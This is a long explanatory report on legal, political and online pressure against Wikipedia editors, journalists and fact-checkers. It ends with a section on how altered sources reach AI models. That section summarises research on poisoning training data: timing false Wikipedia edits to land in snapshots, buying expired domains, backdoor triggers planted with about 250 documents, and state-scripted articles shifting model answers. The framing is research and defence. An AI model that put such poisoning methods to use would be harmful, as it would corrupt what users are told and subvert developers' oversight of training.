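Editors can open an account without giving their real name or an email address. The Foundation logs each editor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and some browser details, and normally keeps these logs for no more than 90 days. To trace an edit to a person, a plaintiff usually needs one court order to get the IP address from the Foundation and another to make the internet provider identify the customer who was using it.

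Because logs are kept only briefly, an editor who stopped editing a year ago has left little behind except perhaps an email address, while an active editor keeps producing new logs. The short retention period probably explains why France's request failed in 2010. Editors without an account used to be more exposed because Wikipedia published their IP addresses beside their edits. Temporary accounts have since replaced that practice. Anyone with enough money can also try to identify editors without going to court, as the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, planned to do.

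### ANI against the Wikimedia Foundation

Asian News International (ANI) is one of India's largest news agencies. In July 2024 its parent company sued the Foundation in the Delhi High Court for 20 million rupees, about $240,000. The Wikipedia article on ANI included accusations that the agency had been a propaganda tool for the government, had distributed material from a network of fake news websites and had misreported events. Editors had cited the BBC, *Politico* and the Indian magazine *The Caravan*, among others. Newslaundry, an Indian media watchdog, pointed out that ANI had not included any of these publishers in its complaint.

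This was a surprising choice, since retractions by the publishers would have left the editors without sources. But the Foundation may be an easier opponent. A publisher can defend its reporting with notes and witnesses, while the Foundation didn't write the article and can only point to the footnotes.

In August 2024 Justice Navin Chawla gave the Foundation two weeks to identify three editors who had worked on the article. When the deadline passed, he warned that he could have the government block Wikipedia. "If you don't like India, please don't work in India," he said. The Foundation appealed, arguing that a court should find at least an initial case for defamation before ordering anyone's identity disclosed. The appeal judges called its refusal "extremely disturbing".

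ANI and the Foundation agreed in November 2024 that the Foundation would forward the court papers to the editors itself and give their email details to the judge under seal. ANI could then bring its claim against the editors, but for now would not learn who they were.

Wikipedia's editors had meanwhile written an article about the lawsuit that included criticism of Chawla's order. The appeal judges objected that the article interfered with a pending case and ordered the Foundation to take it down within 36 hours. On 21 October the Foundation hid it from readers and editors. Volunteers could reverse Mathis's action in France, but not the Foundation's. The article stayed hidden for more than six months.

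In March 2025 a panel of India's Supreme Court asked why the High Court was "so touchy" and called it "ironical" that a news agency, which depends on a free press, wanted to censor Wikipedia. On 9 May the Supreme Court overturned the takedown order, and the Foundation restored the article soon afterwards.

The original dispute has moved more slowly. In April 2025 the High Court ordered the Foundation to remove the passages about ANI and to stop users from publishing anything defamatory about the agency. Within weeks the Supreme Court set the order aside as too broad to carry out, but allowed ANI to apply again. ANI has done so, and the next hearing is on 27 January 2027. Two and a half years after ANI sued, no court has finally decided whether the accusations are defamatory.

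### The Portuguese suit

Caesar DePaço, a Portuguese-American businessman, had more success in court than ANI. He sued the Foundation in Portugal in 2021, saying Wikipedia's articles about him damaged his reputation. After four years of litigation, the Foundation had to remove disputed passages, which it did in August 2025, and disclose limited personal data about editors who had worked on the articles.

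This result is more worrying for editors than the Indian one, though it attracted less attention. The Foundation can restore a deleted passage if a later court allows it, but it cannot undo the disclosure of an editor's name to a plaintiff. An editor who contributed to an article years ago may also not know that its subject has sued until the Foundation contacts them.

### The case for naming editors

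ANI and DePaço have a serious argument that someone defamed on Wikipedia may have nobody to sue if the editor is anonymous and the host is immune. If a newspaper publishes a libel, the victim can sue its publisher and often a named reporter. On Wikipedia, the author is usually a pseudonym and the host says it is not the author. American law shields websites from most liability for what their users write, and Indian law offers similar protection on certain conditions. The Delhi judges made roughly the same argument when they said that the editors should defend the text, and that the Foundation could lose its legal protection if it did so itself.

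ANI also complained that it could not correct the article because Wikipedia had locked it. Editors locked it after a dispute in 2020, in which new accounts kept removing the critical material. But the lock also means that someone with a genuine correction has to persuade the editors they are complaining about.

A court can order a false statement removed without knowing who wrote it, though, so a plaintiff needs a name mainly to claim damages or punish the editor. The Foundation's proposal that courts first look at the strength of the claim would meet most of the plaintiffs' concern, because those with a good case would still get the name. It would also stop people from using weak claims to identify their critics. The Delhi compromise is also better than full disclosure, because an editor can answer the claim without the plaintiff learning their identity. But it only works if editors trust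 the judge to keep their names secret, and editors in Belarus would be unwise to do so.

### What hostility does to volunteers

Most editors will never face arrest or a lawsuit, and insults from other users are much more common. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the Internet* (2026) puts the number of editors at nearly 250,000, and only eight people are known to have gone to prison for editing. Five are from Belarus and two from Saudi Arabia. The eighth is Bassel Khartabil, whom Syria executed in 2015. His link to Wikipedia is less certain because he also worked on several other online projects.

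*Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023) provides the best evidence on how insults affect editors. It analysed 57 million comments on the personal talk pages of 8.5 million editors, covering 20 years and six languages. It counted a comment as toxic if a program predicted that about eight in ten people would call it toxic.

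They then counted the days on which each editor made at least one edit, in the 100 days before the comment and the 100 days after. People tend to receive comments when they are busy, so some decline afterwards is normal. To allow for this, the researchers compared editors who received a toxic comment with similarly active editors who received an ordinary one:

effect = (days after toxic comment − days before) − (days after ordinary comment − days before)

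In an invented example, insulted editors drop from 20 active days to 17, while the comparison group drops from 20 to 18. The effect is the difference between the two drops, or one lost active day per editor.

The measured loss was 1.2 days on English Wikipedia, based on 36,332 editors who had received a toxic comment. The loss ranged from 0.3 days in Italian to 1.9 in French and was statistically significant in all six languages. The scoring program may be stricter in some languages than others, so these figures do not show that French editors are more sensitive than Italian ones.

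The average of about a day combines editors who carry on as before with others who leave for good. Newcomers are the most vulnerable. Those who received a toxic comment after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue than those who did not. Many would have left anyway, since 47% of editors on English Wikipedia stop after a single edit. The chance of leaving falls to 0.7% by the hundredth edit.

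The study does not prove that the insults caused the losses. As Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge, a quarrel elsewhere on the site could lead both to an insult and to an editor's departure. The comparison group was also matched on how much people edited, not on how they behaved, so a vandal who got an angry message and was then blocked would count as lost activity, even though the block helped Wikipedia. Still, harsher comments went with larger losses, as one would expect if insults drive people away. In a 2015 survey of 3,845 editors, 20% of those who had witnessed harassment also said they had stopped contributing for a while, and 5% said they had stopped completely. However, people who volunteer for a harassment survey may have had worse experiences than most.

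Ordinary rudeness is also a poor guide to organised pressure. Someone who wants one sentence changed only needs to wear down the few editors who would restore the original, not reduce activity across Wikipedia. The researchers simulated an attack in which every newcomer to English Wikipedia received toxic comments after their first two edits, and in the simulation the number of active editors fell considerably. But the simulation assumes that the comments themselves cause people to leave, which is still in doubt.

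Ryan McGrady, a researcher and longtime Wikipedia editor, studied two decades of the site's moderation records. In *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (The Conversation, 2026), he concludes that moderators' behaviour has changed in ways that seem to protect the quality of articles but make it harder to recruit and keep new volunteers. Because stricter moderation also drives away newcomers, outside pressure may not fully explain the loss of editors. McGrady thinks political attacks have affected volunteers less than their growing sense of duty to readers has.

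English Wikipedia has had about 40,000 regular contributors since 2010, while the number of articles has grown from 1 million in 2006 to more than 7 million. The number of administrators has fallen by more than half since 2011, when there were almost 1,800, and some of the rest are inactive. There are now more than 8,000 articles for each administrator, and Wikipedia cannot simply hire more administrators, as a commercial platform could.

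## Online abuse, lawsuits and lost funding for journalists and fact-checkers, from 2016

Journalists usually sign their work, so nobody needs a court order to identify them. Most also have a publisher that can hire a lawyer and refuse to change the text. People who object to a report have therefore tried to ruin the reporter's reputation, use up the publisher's money or shut its staff out of events. Many fact-checkers were also vulnerable because they relied on Meta for much of their income.

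### The campaign against Maria Ressa

Maria Ressa, a former CNN correspondent, co-founded the news site Rappler in Manila. In October 2016, a few months after Rodrigo Duterte became president of the Philippines, Rappler published a three-part investigation into networks of fake accounts that supported him. Ressa wrote two of the parts. Her Facebook page then received its largest surge of attacks, and at one point she counted more than 90 hate messages an hour.

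Pro-Duterte bloggers spread short accusations that strangers could repeat. Mocha Uson, who later joined Duterte's communications office, spread the word "presstitute". In May 2017 RJ Nieto started the hashtag #ArrestMariaRessa while accompanying Duterte on a state visit to Russia. Bloggers also urged their followers to post on Ressa's page to prove that they were not fake accounts, so real people joined the fake accounts there. Someone published her email and office address, and in February 2019 Duterte supporters came to the newsroom and held up signs against its glass walls.

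The International Center for Journalists (ICFJ), an American non-profit organisation, studied the abuse with the University of Sheffield and Rappler. ICFJ's *Maria Ressa* (2021) covers 399,131 tweets from December 2019 to February 2021 and about 56,400 Facebook posts and comments from 2016 to 2021. A language-processing program picked out the most explicit abuse, fewer than 3,000 items. Almost 60% of the abuse attacked Ressa's credibility, with phrases such as "fake news queen", and just over 40% attacked her personally, including with sexist and racist insults and threats of rape and murder.

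These percentages are shares of the abuse that the program found, not of all the posts. A separate analysis of 9,433 comments on Ressa's Facebook page gives a better idea of what she saw there. Attacks made up 54% of the comments and support 4%, or about 14 attacks for each supportive comment.

The program probably missed a lot of abuse. It worked mainly on English, could not detect threats inside images, and by its makers' estimate caught only about half of the abusive messages in English. Ressa said the worst abuse came through private messages, which the study left out. The program also counted some insults, such as "moron", that were unpleasant but not threatening. Rappler helped produce this study of attacks on its own chief executive, so it had an interest in the result.

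Attacks on credibility can reduce the effect of a report even when its text is unchanged. Rappler's investigation stayed online, but a reader who believes that Ressa invents the news has no reason to trust it.

Some evidence suggests that the abuse was coordinated. Graphika, a company that maps online networks, examined 196,000 tweets from the nine days around Ressa's libel conviction in June 2020 and found that more than 40 pro-Duterte accounts had each mentioned her over 30 times. Many of the pro-Duterte accounts were new and had few followers, as would be expected of accounts created in bulk. Facebook separately removed a network run from China that had attacked her. But 878 accounts wrote the roughly 1,200 abusive tweets in the main sample, and none wrote more than 13. The accounts that were still active were almost five years old on average. This looks more like many angry people than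 a small team with throwaway accounts, although a campaign can easily use both.

### From hashtags to arrest warrants

In July 2017 Duterte used his State of the Nation address to accuse Rappler of being foreign-owned, which Philippine law forbids for news media. Nieto had made the same accusation online two months earlier. Rappler received its first subpoena just over a week after the speech, and in January 2018 the corporate regulator revoked its licence. Police arrested Ressa in February 2019 and again in March. Altogether, Rappler, Ressa and her colleagues have faced 23 legal cases, according to ICFJ's *Key Case Against Maria Ressa and Rappler Comes to an End* (2026).

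ICFJ concluded that the online abuse had created an "enabling environment" for the prosecutions. The order of events fits that conclusion, but it fits equally well with the possibility that officials already wanted to prosecute Ressa and encouraged the abuse as part of the same plan. In that case, they might have prosecuted her without it. The prosecutions also contributed to the abuse, since her conviction set off one of its three largest spikes on Twitter.

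That conviction concerned a 2012 article reporting that the country's chief justice had used a businessman's vehicle. The businessman complained in December 2017. Investigators rejected the complaint in February 2018 but reversed their decision a month later. The article predated the "cyber libel" law, so prosecutors relied on a 2014 version in which Rappler had corrected a spelling mistake. Treating such a correction as a new publication gives editors a reason to leave old mistakes alone. A Manila court convicted Ressa and Reynaldo Santos, who had written the article.

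In March 2026 the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer, asked the Supreme Court to acquit Ressa and Santos, Manila Bulletin's *OSG asks SC to acquit Rappler's Ressa, Santos of cyber libel* (2026) reported. The request was based on the time limit for filing charges. The Supreme Court had cut that limit to one year for cyber libel, and the businessman had found the article in 2016, about three years before prosecutors filed charges, according to GMA News. As in the Greek deficit case, the legal argument now has little to do with whether the published statement was true. The court has not yet ruled, and Ressa and Santos still face up to six years and nine months in prison.

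Rappler won the licence case. The Court of Appeals ruled in its favour, the Solicitor General withdrew a further challenge, and the Supreme Court closed the case in a decision dated 20 January 2026, according to Doughty Street Chambers, whose barristers represent Ressa. Rappler kept publishing throughout the eight-year case. Duterte had been out of office for more than three years when it ended, so his departure may have helped Rappler as much as its legal arguments did. Ressa is on bail and also faces tax charges that stem from the same ownership claim.

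The clearest change to a published record was at another news site, the Philippine Star. In February 2019, days after Ressa's first arrest, it removed a 2002 article about the same businessman after his representatives raised the possibility of legal action. The Star had not been charged with anything, but its editors had just seen what happened to Rappler.

On 2 December 2026 Ressa testified at Duterte's trial at the International Criminal Court in The Hague that online attacks had led to physical harm. *Ressa’s testimony proves a culture of impunity during Duterte presidency* (Umil, 2026) reports that she cited the killings of 23 journalists and 66 lawyers during his presidency. Those totals show how dangerous the country was, but not how many of the killings began with online abuse.

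### How common the abuse is

Ressa is unusually famous, so her case is weak evidence of what most reporters experience. The largest recent survey comes from UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) analyses answers collected between August and November 2025 from 641 women in 119 countries who work as journalists, activists or human rights defenders. Of the journalists and other media workers, 75% had experienced online violence, such as harassment, threats or doxxing, in their work. The figure in a similar 2020 survey was 73%, and the difference is not statistically significant.

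Almost 24% of all the women who answered the question said that, as far as they knew, the abuse had involved AI. Among journalists it was 19%, or about 61 of 314. People can't always tell whether a program wrote an insult, so the true share could be higher or lower. Only about 5% of the journalists said someone had made a deepfake or manipulated image of them, so most of the AI-assisted abuse they reported must have taken another form, such as text, but the survey had no question about which.

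The sharpest change was in offline harm. In 2025, 42% of the women journalists said they had suffered offline abuse, harassment or attacks connected with online violence, compared with 20% in 2020. If online abuse was about as common as before, it may have become more dangerous. The two groups of respondents may also have differed. UN Women and its partners sent the survey through their own networks and asked people to pass it on, and a woman who has suffered a serious attack has more reason to answer. The researchers say the results are not generalisable.

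In a second report on the same survey, Posetti, Williams and colleagues (2026) examined how the women had responded. Among journalists, 45% said they censored themselves on social media, up from 30% in 2020, and 22% said they did so at work. The figure for work is the closest either report comes to measuring damage to the factual record. It suggests that abuse affects what some reporters publish, but it doesn't show whether they softened a sentence, avoided a subject or dropped an investigation that would have proved correct. One respondent, a journalist and community organiser, had resigned from her job in December 2023 and was living on rice porridge.

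### How a lawsuit works when it fails

Rappler spent eight years on its licence case before winning it. Private claimants can also draw journalists into long court cases by filing a strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP), a term the American scholars George Pring and Penelope Canan coined in 1988.

As an invented example, suppose that a rich claimant sues a small news site over an accurate report. The site would spend €80,000 on its defence and has a 95% chance of winning. If it wins, it gets back 60% of its costs and is left €32,000 poorer. If it loses, it pays all its own costs and €50,000 in damages. The expected cost of fighting is:

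0.95 × €32,000 + 0.05 × €130,000 = €36,900

More than four-fifths of that sum comes from the outcome where the site wins. Deleting the report costs nothing, so an editor who is sure of the facts may still delete it. The claimant also spends money on lawyers, but can justify the expense as a way to deter other reporters.

Daphne Caruana Galizia, an investigative journalist in Malta, had 48 libel cases pending when a car bomb killed her on 16 October 2017. The claimants included ministers, opposition politicians, business people and magistrates. Five were criminal complaints, which ended with her death, but 42 civil suits passed to her husband and sons, according to Bodrero's *Contrasto alle Slapp, la legge (imperfetta) in onore di Daphne Caruana Galizia* (2026). Over the next nine years, the family won the suits or the claimants withdrew them, until only one remained. None of the finished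 cases established that she had been wrong, but her family had to deal with them while grieving. In September 2026 a jury acquitted the businessman accused of ordering her murder.

The remaining suit is hard to classify. Joseph Muscat, then prime minister, and his wife filed it about six months before the murder, over a report that she owned a company in Panama. In 2018 a magistrate's inquiry found no evidence for that claim, so Muscat has a real grievance, but he is now pursuing people who did not write the report. Corinne Vella, Caruana Galizia's sister, told Bodrero that he calls her a liar and wants damages, and that the family will not give in to "extortion".

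The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe (CASE), a group of campaigning organisations, keeps the main European count of these lawsuits. It recorded 167 new suits in 2024 and 166 in 2023, according to SafeJournalists' *2025 Report*. Its total since 2010 rose from 1,049 to 1,303, but about 87 of the added cases were older ones it had only just found. Blueprint for Free Speech's *CASE Report 2025* describes such suits as "on the rise", although CASE's yearly count rose by only one. The count depends on campaigners' judgement of claimants' motives, which only a court can settle. It excludes cases where editors gave in to a lawyer's letter before anyone sued.

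### What the European directive changes

In April 2024 the European Union adopted a directive against such suits, often called Daphne's law. It lets a court dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, and the claimant has to show that the claim deserves a full hearing. The court can also make the claimant deposit money for the defendant's costs and pay those costs in full at the end, and it can penalise the claimant for abusing the process. In the example above, an early dismissal with full costs would spare the news site nearly all of the €32,000 it loses even when it wins.

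The directive has large gaps. It covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, according to the International Press Institute (IPI), so it doesn't cover criminal libel, the charge on which the Manila court convicted Ressa. It also doesn't cover suits in which both sides live in the same country as the court and everything else relevant happened there. Many of the people who sued Caruana Galizia, a Maltese journalist, were Maltese officials who filed their suits in Malta, so the directive might not have helped her much. The European Commission has recommended that governments protect defendants in domestic cases too, but the recommendation isn't binding.

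Member states had until 7 May 2026 to write the directive into national law. On 15 July the Commission opened proceedings against 14 of them, including Germany, Italy and Spain, for failing to report that they had fully done so (EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026) lists all 14). The other 12 states bound by the directive had reported full compliance. Denmark is not bound by it because it does not take part in this area of EU law.

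France was one of them, but it acted by government decree a week before the deadline. *Transposition de la directive anti-SLAPP en droit français* (Granchet, 2026) describes the result as a disappointment to defenders of free expression. Justin Borg-Barthet, a law professor at the University of Aberdeen, told members of the European Parliament in November that several countries had done only the minimum, according to Scottish Legal News' *Aberdeen academic addresses European Parliament on anti-SLAPP protections*. CASE's latest figures end before any of the deadlines passed, so it is too early to tell whether the new rules discourage claimants.

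### The Associated Press and the Gulf of Mexico

In February 2025 the White House openly told the Associated Press (AP) to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America", whereas most pressure on journalists comes with some other explanation, such as tax law or a damaged reputation. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to use the new name, but the AP decided to keep the old name and mention the new one. Many other newsrooms follow the AP's style guide, so a change there would have spread well beyond its own reports.

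On 11 February the White House warned the AP that it would lose access to the Oval Office unless it changed its style, and turned away an AP reporter that day. The White House soon extended the ban to Air Force One. Trump said the ban would last until the agency agreed to use the new name.

A place name is partly a matter of convention, so each side could claim to be accurate. The AP argued that Mexico also borders the gulf, that an American order has no force there and that its readers around the world need a name they recognise. It did adopt Trump's other new name, Mount McKinley, because that mountain lies entirely within the United States. The White House replied that "Gulf of America" was now the official name and that nobody has a right to be one of the few journalists in the president's office. The argument about access is stronger, but it has no bearing on what the gulf is called.

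The AP sued three White House officials. In April 2025 Judge Trevor McFadden, whom Trump had appointed, ruled that the president need not admit any journalists to the Oval Office, but that if he admits some he cannot exclude others because of their viewpoint. The White House then abolished the place reserved for news agencies in the small group of journalists that follows the president, so Reuters and Bloomberg also lost their guaranteed access. In June an appeals panel voted two to one to suspend most of McFadden's order. The majority reasoned that the president may choose whom to invite into private workspaces like the Oval Office, even by viewpoint. In July the full appeals court declined to intervene, so the White House could keep the AP out of those spaces while the appeal continued.

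The AP did not change its usage. Google Maps began showing "Gulf of America" to users in the United States because its existing practice was to follow the federal government's database of place names. Trump could therefore change the map by changing the database, without threatening Google.

### Meta stops paying American fact-checkers

In December 2016 Facebook, now part of Meta, began paying outside organisations to check posts on its platform. The fact-checkers chose which claims to examine and published their verdicts. Meta then labelled the posts they rated false and showed those posts to fewer people, so the verdicts affected what a very large audience saw. Meta's payments became an important source of income for many fact-checking organisations.

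Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the end of the company's American fact-checking programme on 7 January 2025, saying that the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". Meta replaced them with Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections. A note appears only if users who usually disagree rate it as helpful. The American programme stopped in April, while the programmes in other countries continued for the time being.

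Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison in a book published the year before Meta decided to stop buying the fact-checkers' service. When a reporter asked whether the decision was a response to his threats, Trump said "probably". If he was right, the fact-checkers lost their income because of pressure on their customer, without receiving a demand that they could refuse. Meta was free to stop buying the service, and it did not ask anyone to change a verdict. Existing verdicts remained on the fact-checkers' own websites, but they lost the label beside the false post, where most people would have seen the correction.

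### Were the fact-checkers biased?

Critics of fact-checking have some good examples. In October 2020 Facebook limited the spread of a *New York Post* story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter while it waited for fact-checkers to examine it. Zuckerberg later said that the company should not have done so. In May 2021 the American fact-checker PolitiFact withdrew its 2020 "Pants on Fire" rating of the claim that the virus behind COVID-19 was man-made. It rightly explained the change, saying that the question had become more disputed. But people who had shared the claim in the meantime had reason to feel that Facebook had silenced them over an open question.

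The critics argue more broadly that a platform should not give a few organisations, staffed largely by people with similar politics, so much influence over what everyone else sees. A fact-checker can be accurate every time and still be biased in choosing which politicians to check.

Research supports the accuracy of fact-checkers' verdicts more than the fairness of their choice of claims. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found 749 claims that both PolitiFact and another American fact-checker, Snopes, had examined. After adjusting for differences between the two rating scales, they found only one pair of conflicting verdicts. This makes careless or arbitrary verdicts unlikely but does not rule out bias, because two organisations with the same leanings could agree and both be wrong.

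Mosleh and colleagues (2024) addressed that problem in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. Users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were over four times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when the sites were rated by a politically balanced group of ordinary people or by Republicans alone. A neutral rule against misinformation would therefore have affected more Trump supporters. The study shows that unequal penalties are not enough to prove bias, but it covered only Twitter's suspensions, so it doesn't establish whether Meta's fact-checkers were biased.

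Community Notes offers another comparison, because ordinary users choose which posts to correct. Renault and colleagues (2025) found that users of X, formerly Twitter, had flagged as misleading more than twice as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Notes need support from people with different views, so liberal fact-checkers are unlikely to be the cause of that gap. Together, the studies suggest that professional fact-checkers were not the main reason conservatives received more corrections. They do not show how much bias there was in individual decisions, such as the one about the laptop story.

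### Visas and advertising

The American government has since used visa and entry restrictions against people who do this work. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the State Department had told consular staff to check applicants for skilled-worker visas for past involvement in "censorship", and had listed fact-checking among the relevant jobs. Later that month the department barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and Clare Melford, whose organisation rates news sites for advertisers. It accused them of pushing American companies to suppress Americans' opinions.

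Under the December instruction, a few years as a fact-checker in Nairobi or Manila could keep an applicant from a career in the United States, even if their verdicts were accurate. A country may decide whom to admit, but publishing verdicts gives a fact-checker none of the power that Breton had held over American platforms.

NewsGuard, an American company, scores news sites out of 100 on criteria such as whether they correct their errors. Advertisers use the scores to avoid advertising beside false stories, so a low score can cost a site money. Conservative outlets, including the broadcaster Newsmax, complained that the scores were politically biased. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, demanded many documents from NewsGuard as part of an inquiry into advertising boycotts. It also approved a merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and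 Interpublic, on conditions that restricted their use of ratings like NewsGuard's.

The FTC argued that advertising companies may break competition law if they agree to deny certain publishers revenue. That concern is legitimate for the advertising companies, but it is less clear why it should apply to NewsGuard, which publishes an opinion that each advertiser can buy or ignore. In February 2026 NewsGuard sued the FTC, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its speech. NewsGuard continued to publish its ratings, but the merger conditions threatened its business with one of the world's largest buyers of advertising.

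## AI systems begin to learn from the same records, from 2023

Before 2023, people who pressured newspapers or Wikipedia editors mainly wanted to change what human readers saw. Many of those readers now ask a chatbot instead, and chatbots get much of their information from the same news reports and encyclopedia articles. A change to one of these sources can therefore reach people who never read it.

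### One altered sentence, two routes

In the burst pipeline example, the regional newspaper reported that oil reached the river. Suppose the pipeline company threatens to sue, and the editor changes the sentence to "oil came close to the river".

Retrieval is the quicker route into an AI answer. When someone asks a chatbot about the spill, its search tool finds current pages and passes them to the model with the question. The chatbot can repeat the new wording as soon as the tool picks up the edited report. At first the tool may also find the news agency's story, which still has the old wording. But Wikipedia's editors need a source that supports their sentence, so some will change the article to match the newspaper. The new wording can also pass into Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, or into an AI system that settles bets. If the newspaper later restores the original, the chatbot's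 answers can revert without any change to the model.

Training is slower and harder to reverse. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new collection of about 2 billion web pages each month. They filter out junk, remove duplicates and train a model to predict the text that remains. Training on each page slightly adjusts billions of numbers in the model, and each number reflects many pages. The model doesn't store the newspaper's page as a file that someone could correct later, so a correction in the newspaper doesn't change a model that has already been trained.

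Earlier crawls still contain the old wording, so a new model will probably train on both versions, but the version that stays online longer has an advantage. FineWeb, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl, removes duplicates within each English crawl but not between crawls. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual sister dataset, but only 58 million after removing repeats. If a crawler captured the river story once before the change and ten times after it, the dataset could hold one copy of the true version and ten of the false one.

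### Small sources with a large effect

Wikipedia is a tiny part of the web. It supplies about 0.04% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, another open training dataset, based on figures in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Developers can compensate by training on good text more than once. OpenAI disclosed in 2020 that Wikipedia made up about 0.6% of the text it collected for GPT-3, but about 3% of the mix it used in training. Companies no longer publish such details for their leading models. An edit to Wikipedia probably still affects a model more than the same edit to an obscure site, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

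Businesses already pay for a better chance that a chatbot will retrieve or cite their pages, a service called generative engine optimisation. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 companies selling this service and puts the market at about $1 billion in 2025. Most of this is ordinary marketing, but it shows that the wording of a chatbot's sources has commercial value. A company that can't outrank an unfavourable news report has a reason to try to get it changed. Wilmot says Wikipedia's influence on AI answers has also encouraged its political critics.

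### Planting text in a training set

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, identified a weakness in how developers obtained Wikipedia's text. Many download snapshots, which are complete copies that Wikipedia publishes at intervals. Editors undo vandalism within a few minutes on average, so a snapshot is unlikely to include a false edit made at a random time. But the copying followed a predictable schedule, so someone could time a false edit to be copied before editors removed it. The false text would then stay in the snapshot after its removal from the live article.

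The researchers warned Wikipedia and proposed copying the articles in a random order or holding back recent edits long enough for trusted editors to undo the bad ones. At the time, they knew of no real attack on a large training dataset.

Carlini and colleagues also studied datasets that store only web addresses, leaving each developer to download the content. They mentioned that an attacker could coerce a website's owner into changing a page, but examined a cheaper method, buying expired domain names. For $60 they could have taken over 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. At that price, an attacker who only wants to corrupt some part of a dataset has little reason to threaten anybody. It would be harder to use this method to make a particular newspaper withdraw a particular sentence.

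Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much planted text an attack needs. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

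The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size tested. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models much harder to poison. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the text.

Nothing else in the training text contradicted what the poisoned documents contained about the trigger. A false claim about a well-known event would appear alongside accurate reports that contradict it, so the proportion of false to true documents may matter in that case. Adding 250 false articles may therefore not be enough to make every model deny that the oil reached the river. An obscure event is more vulnerable, because if only five accurate copies of the river story exist, 250 false ones outnumber them by 50 to one.

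An attacker who plants a trigger wants ordinary users to notice nothing, while the pipeline company wants all of them to get the new wording.

Souly and colleagues also found that poisoning can fade. They taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then trained it further on clean text, and the effect slowly weakened. They don't know whether a false belief would fade the same way, because they tested only triggers.

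### Newspapers that print what the state has written

China's newspapers provide evidence closer to coercion. The central government directs party and commercial papers to print articles scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department, so readers see the government's text under a newspaper's name. Waight and colleagues collected 530,694 of these articles and another 198,872 from an app that distributes approved political content.

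The researchers then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for documents that shared long passages with either collection. They found more than 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the state's wording had already spread to places where readers would not expect it and filters might not catch it.

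To measure the effect, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text. They used three sets of documents: scripted articles, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and ordinary Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the training had no effect. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but had a weaker effect.

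One question was whether China is an autocracy, and the original model answered in Chinese that it is. After extra training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democracy. When the extra training used ordinary web text instead, the model still answered that China is an autocracy.

This changes what a model tells ordinary users, without any trigger. But the articles came after the model's main training, and it had little other Chinese text to offset them. A commercial model trained on a lot of Chinese text would probably need far more than 6,400 articles to change as much.

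Outsiders can't retrain commercial models, so the researchers compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters, who saw both answers in the same language and without labels, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was about 50%. The researchers also tested models on 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its national language. In countries with a less free press, models tended to give more pro-government answers in the national language than in English.

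Messing, who co-wrote the study, repeated the main tests on newer models in 2026. The pattern held, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. The newer models also completed distinctive phrases from Chinese state media much more often than the older ones.

The comparisons between languages are weaker evidence than the Llama experiment. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably for reasons unrelated to scripted news, and developers may tune their models differently in each language. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their results could have another explanation, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results as a whole. That seems right for China, where they found the text in the training data and showed that it can change a model's answers, but for most of the other countries they have only the correlation.

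No published study has measured whether a coerced change to a particular record reached an AI model. The Chinese articles are the nearest case, but they repeat the same messages hundreds of thousands of times, while a typical pressure campaign changes one sentence in one report. A researcher could test this by choosing a report that changed on a known date after a documented threat, then comparing answers about it from models trained before and after that date.

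### Independent news is leaving the training data

Many news publishers now block AI companies' crawlers, often because they don't want to give their work away. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets*, a 2025 paper, warns that the blocking may leave training data with more low-quality or polarised content, because some kinds of publisher block crawlers more than others.

Li and colleagues found that, among pages from state-owned and publicly funded media in English-language crawls, the share from outlets under state editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump began in late 2024, when the number of pages from independent broadcasters, a group that includes the BBC, fell several-fold. The number from controlled outlets changed far less.

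The 93% figure excludes private newspapers, and state media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. Controlled outlets disagree with each other. They include China's Xinhua, Russia's RT, Qatar's Al Jazeera and, since a reclassification in 2025, the American broadcaster Voice of America. Under the 2022 classifications, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

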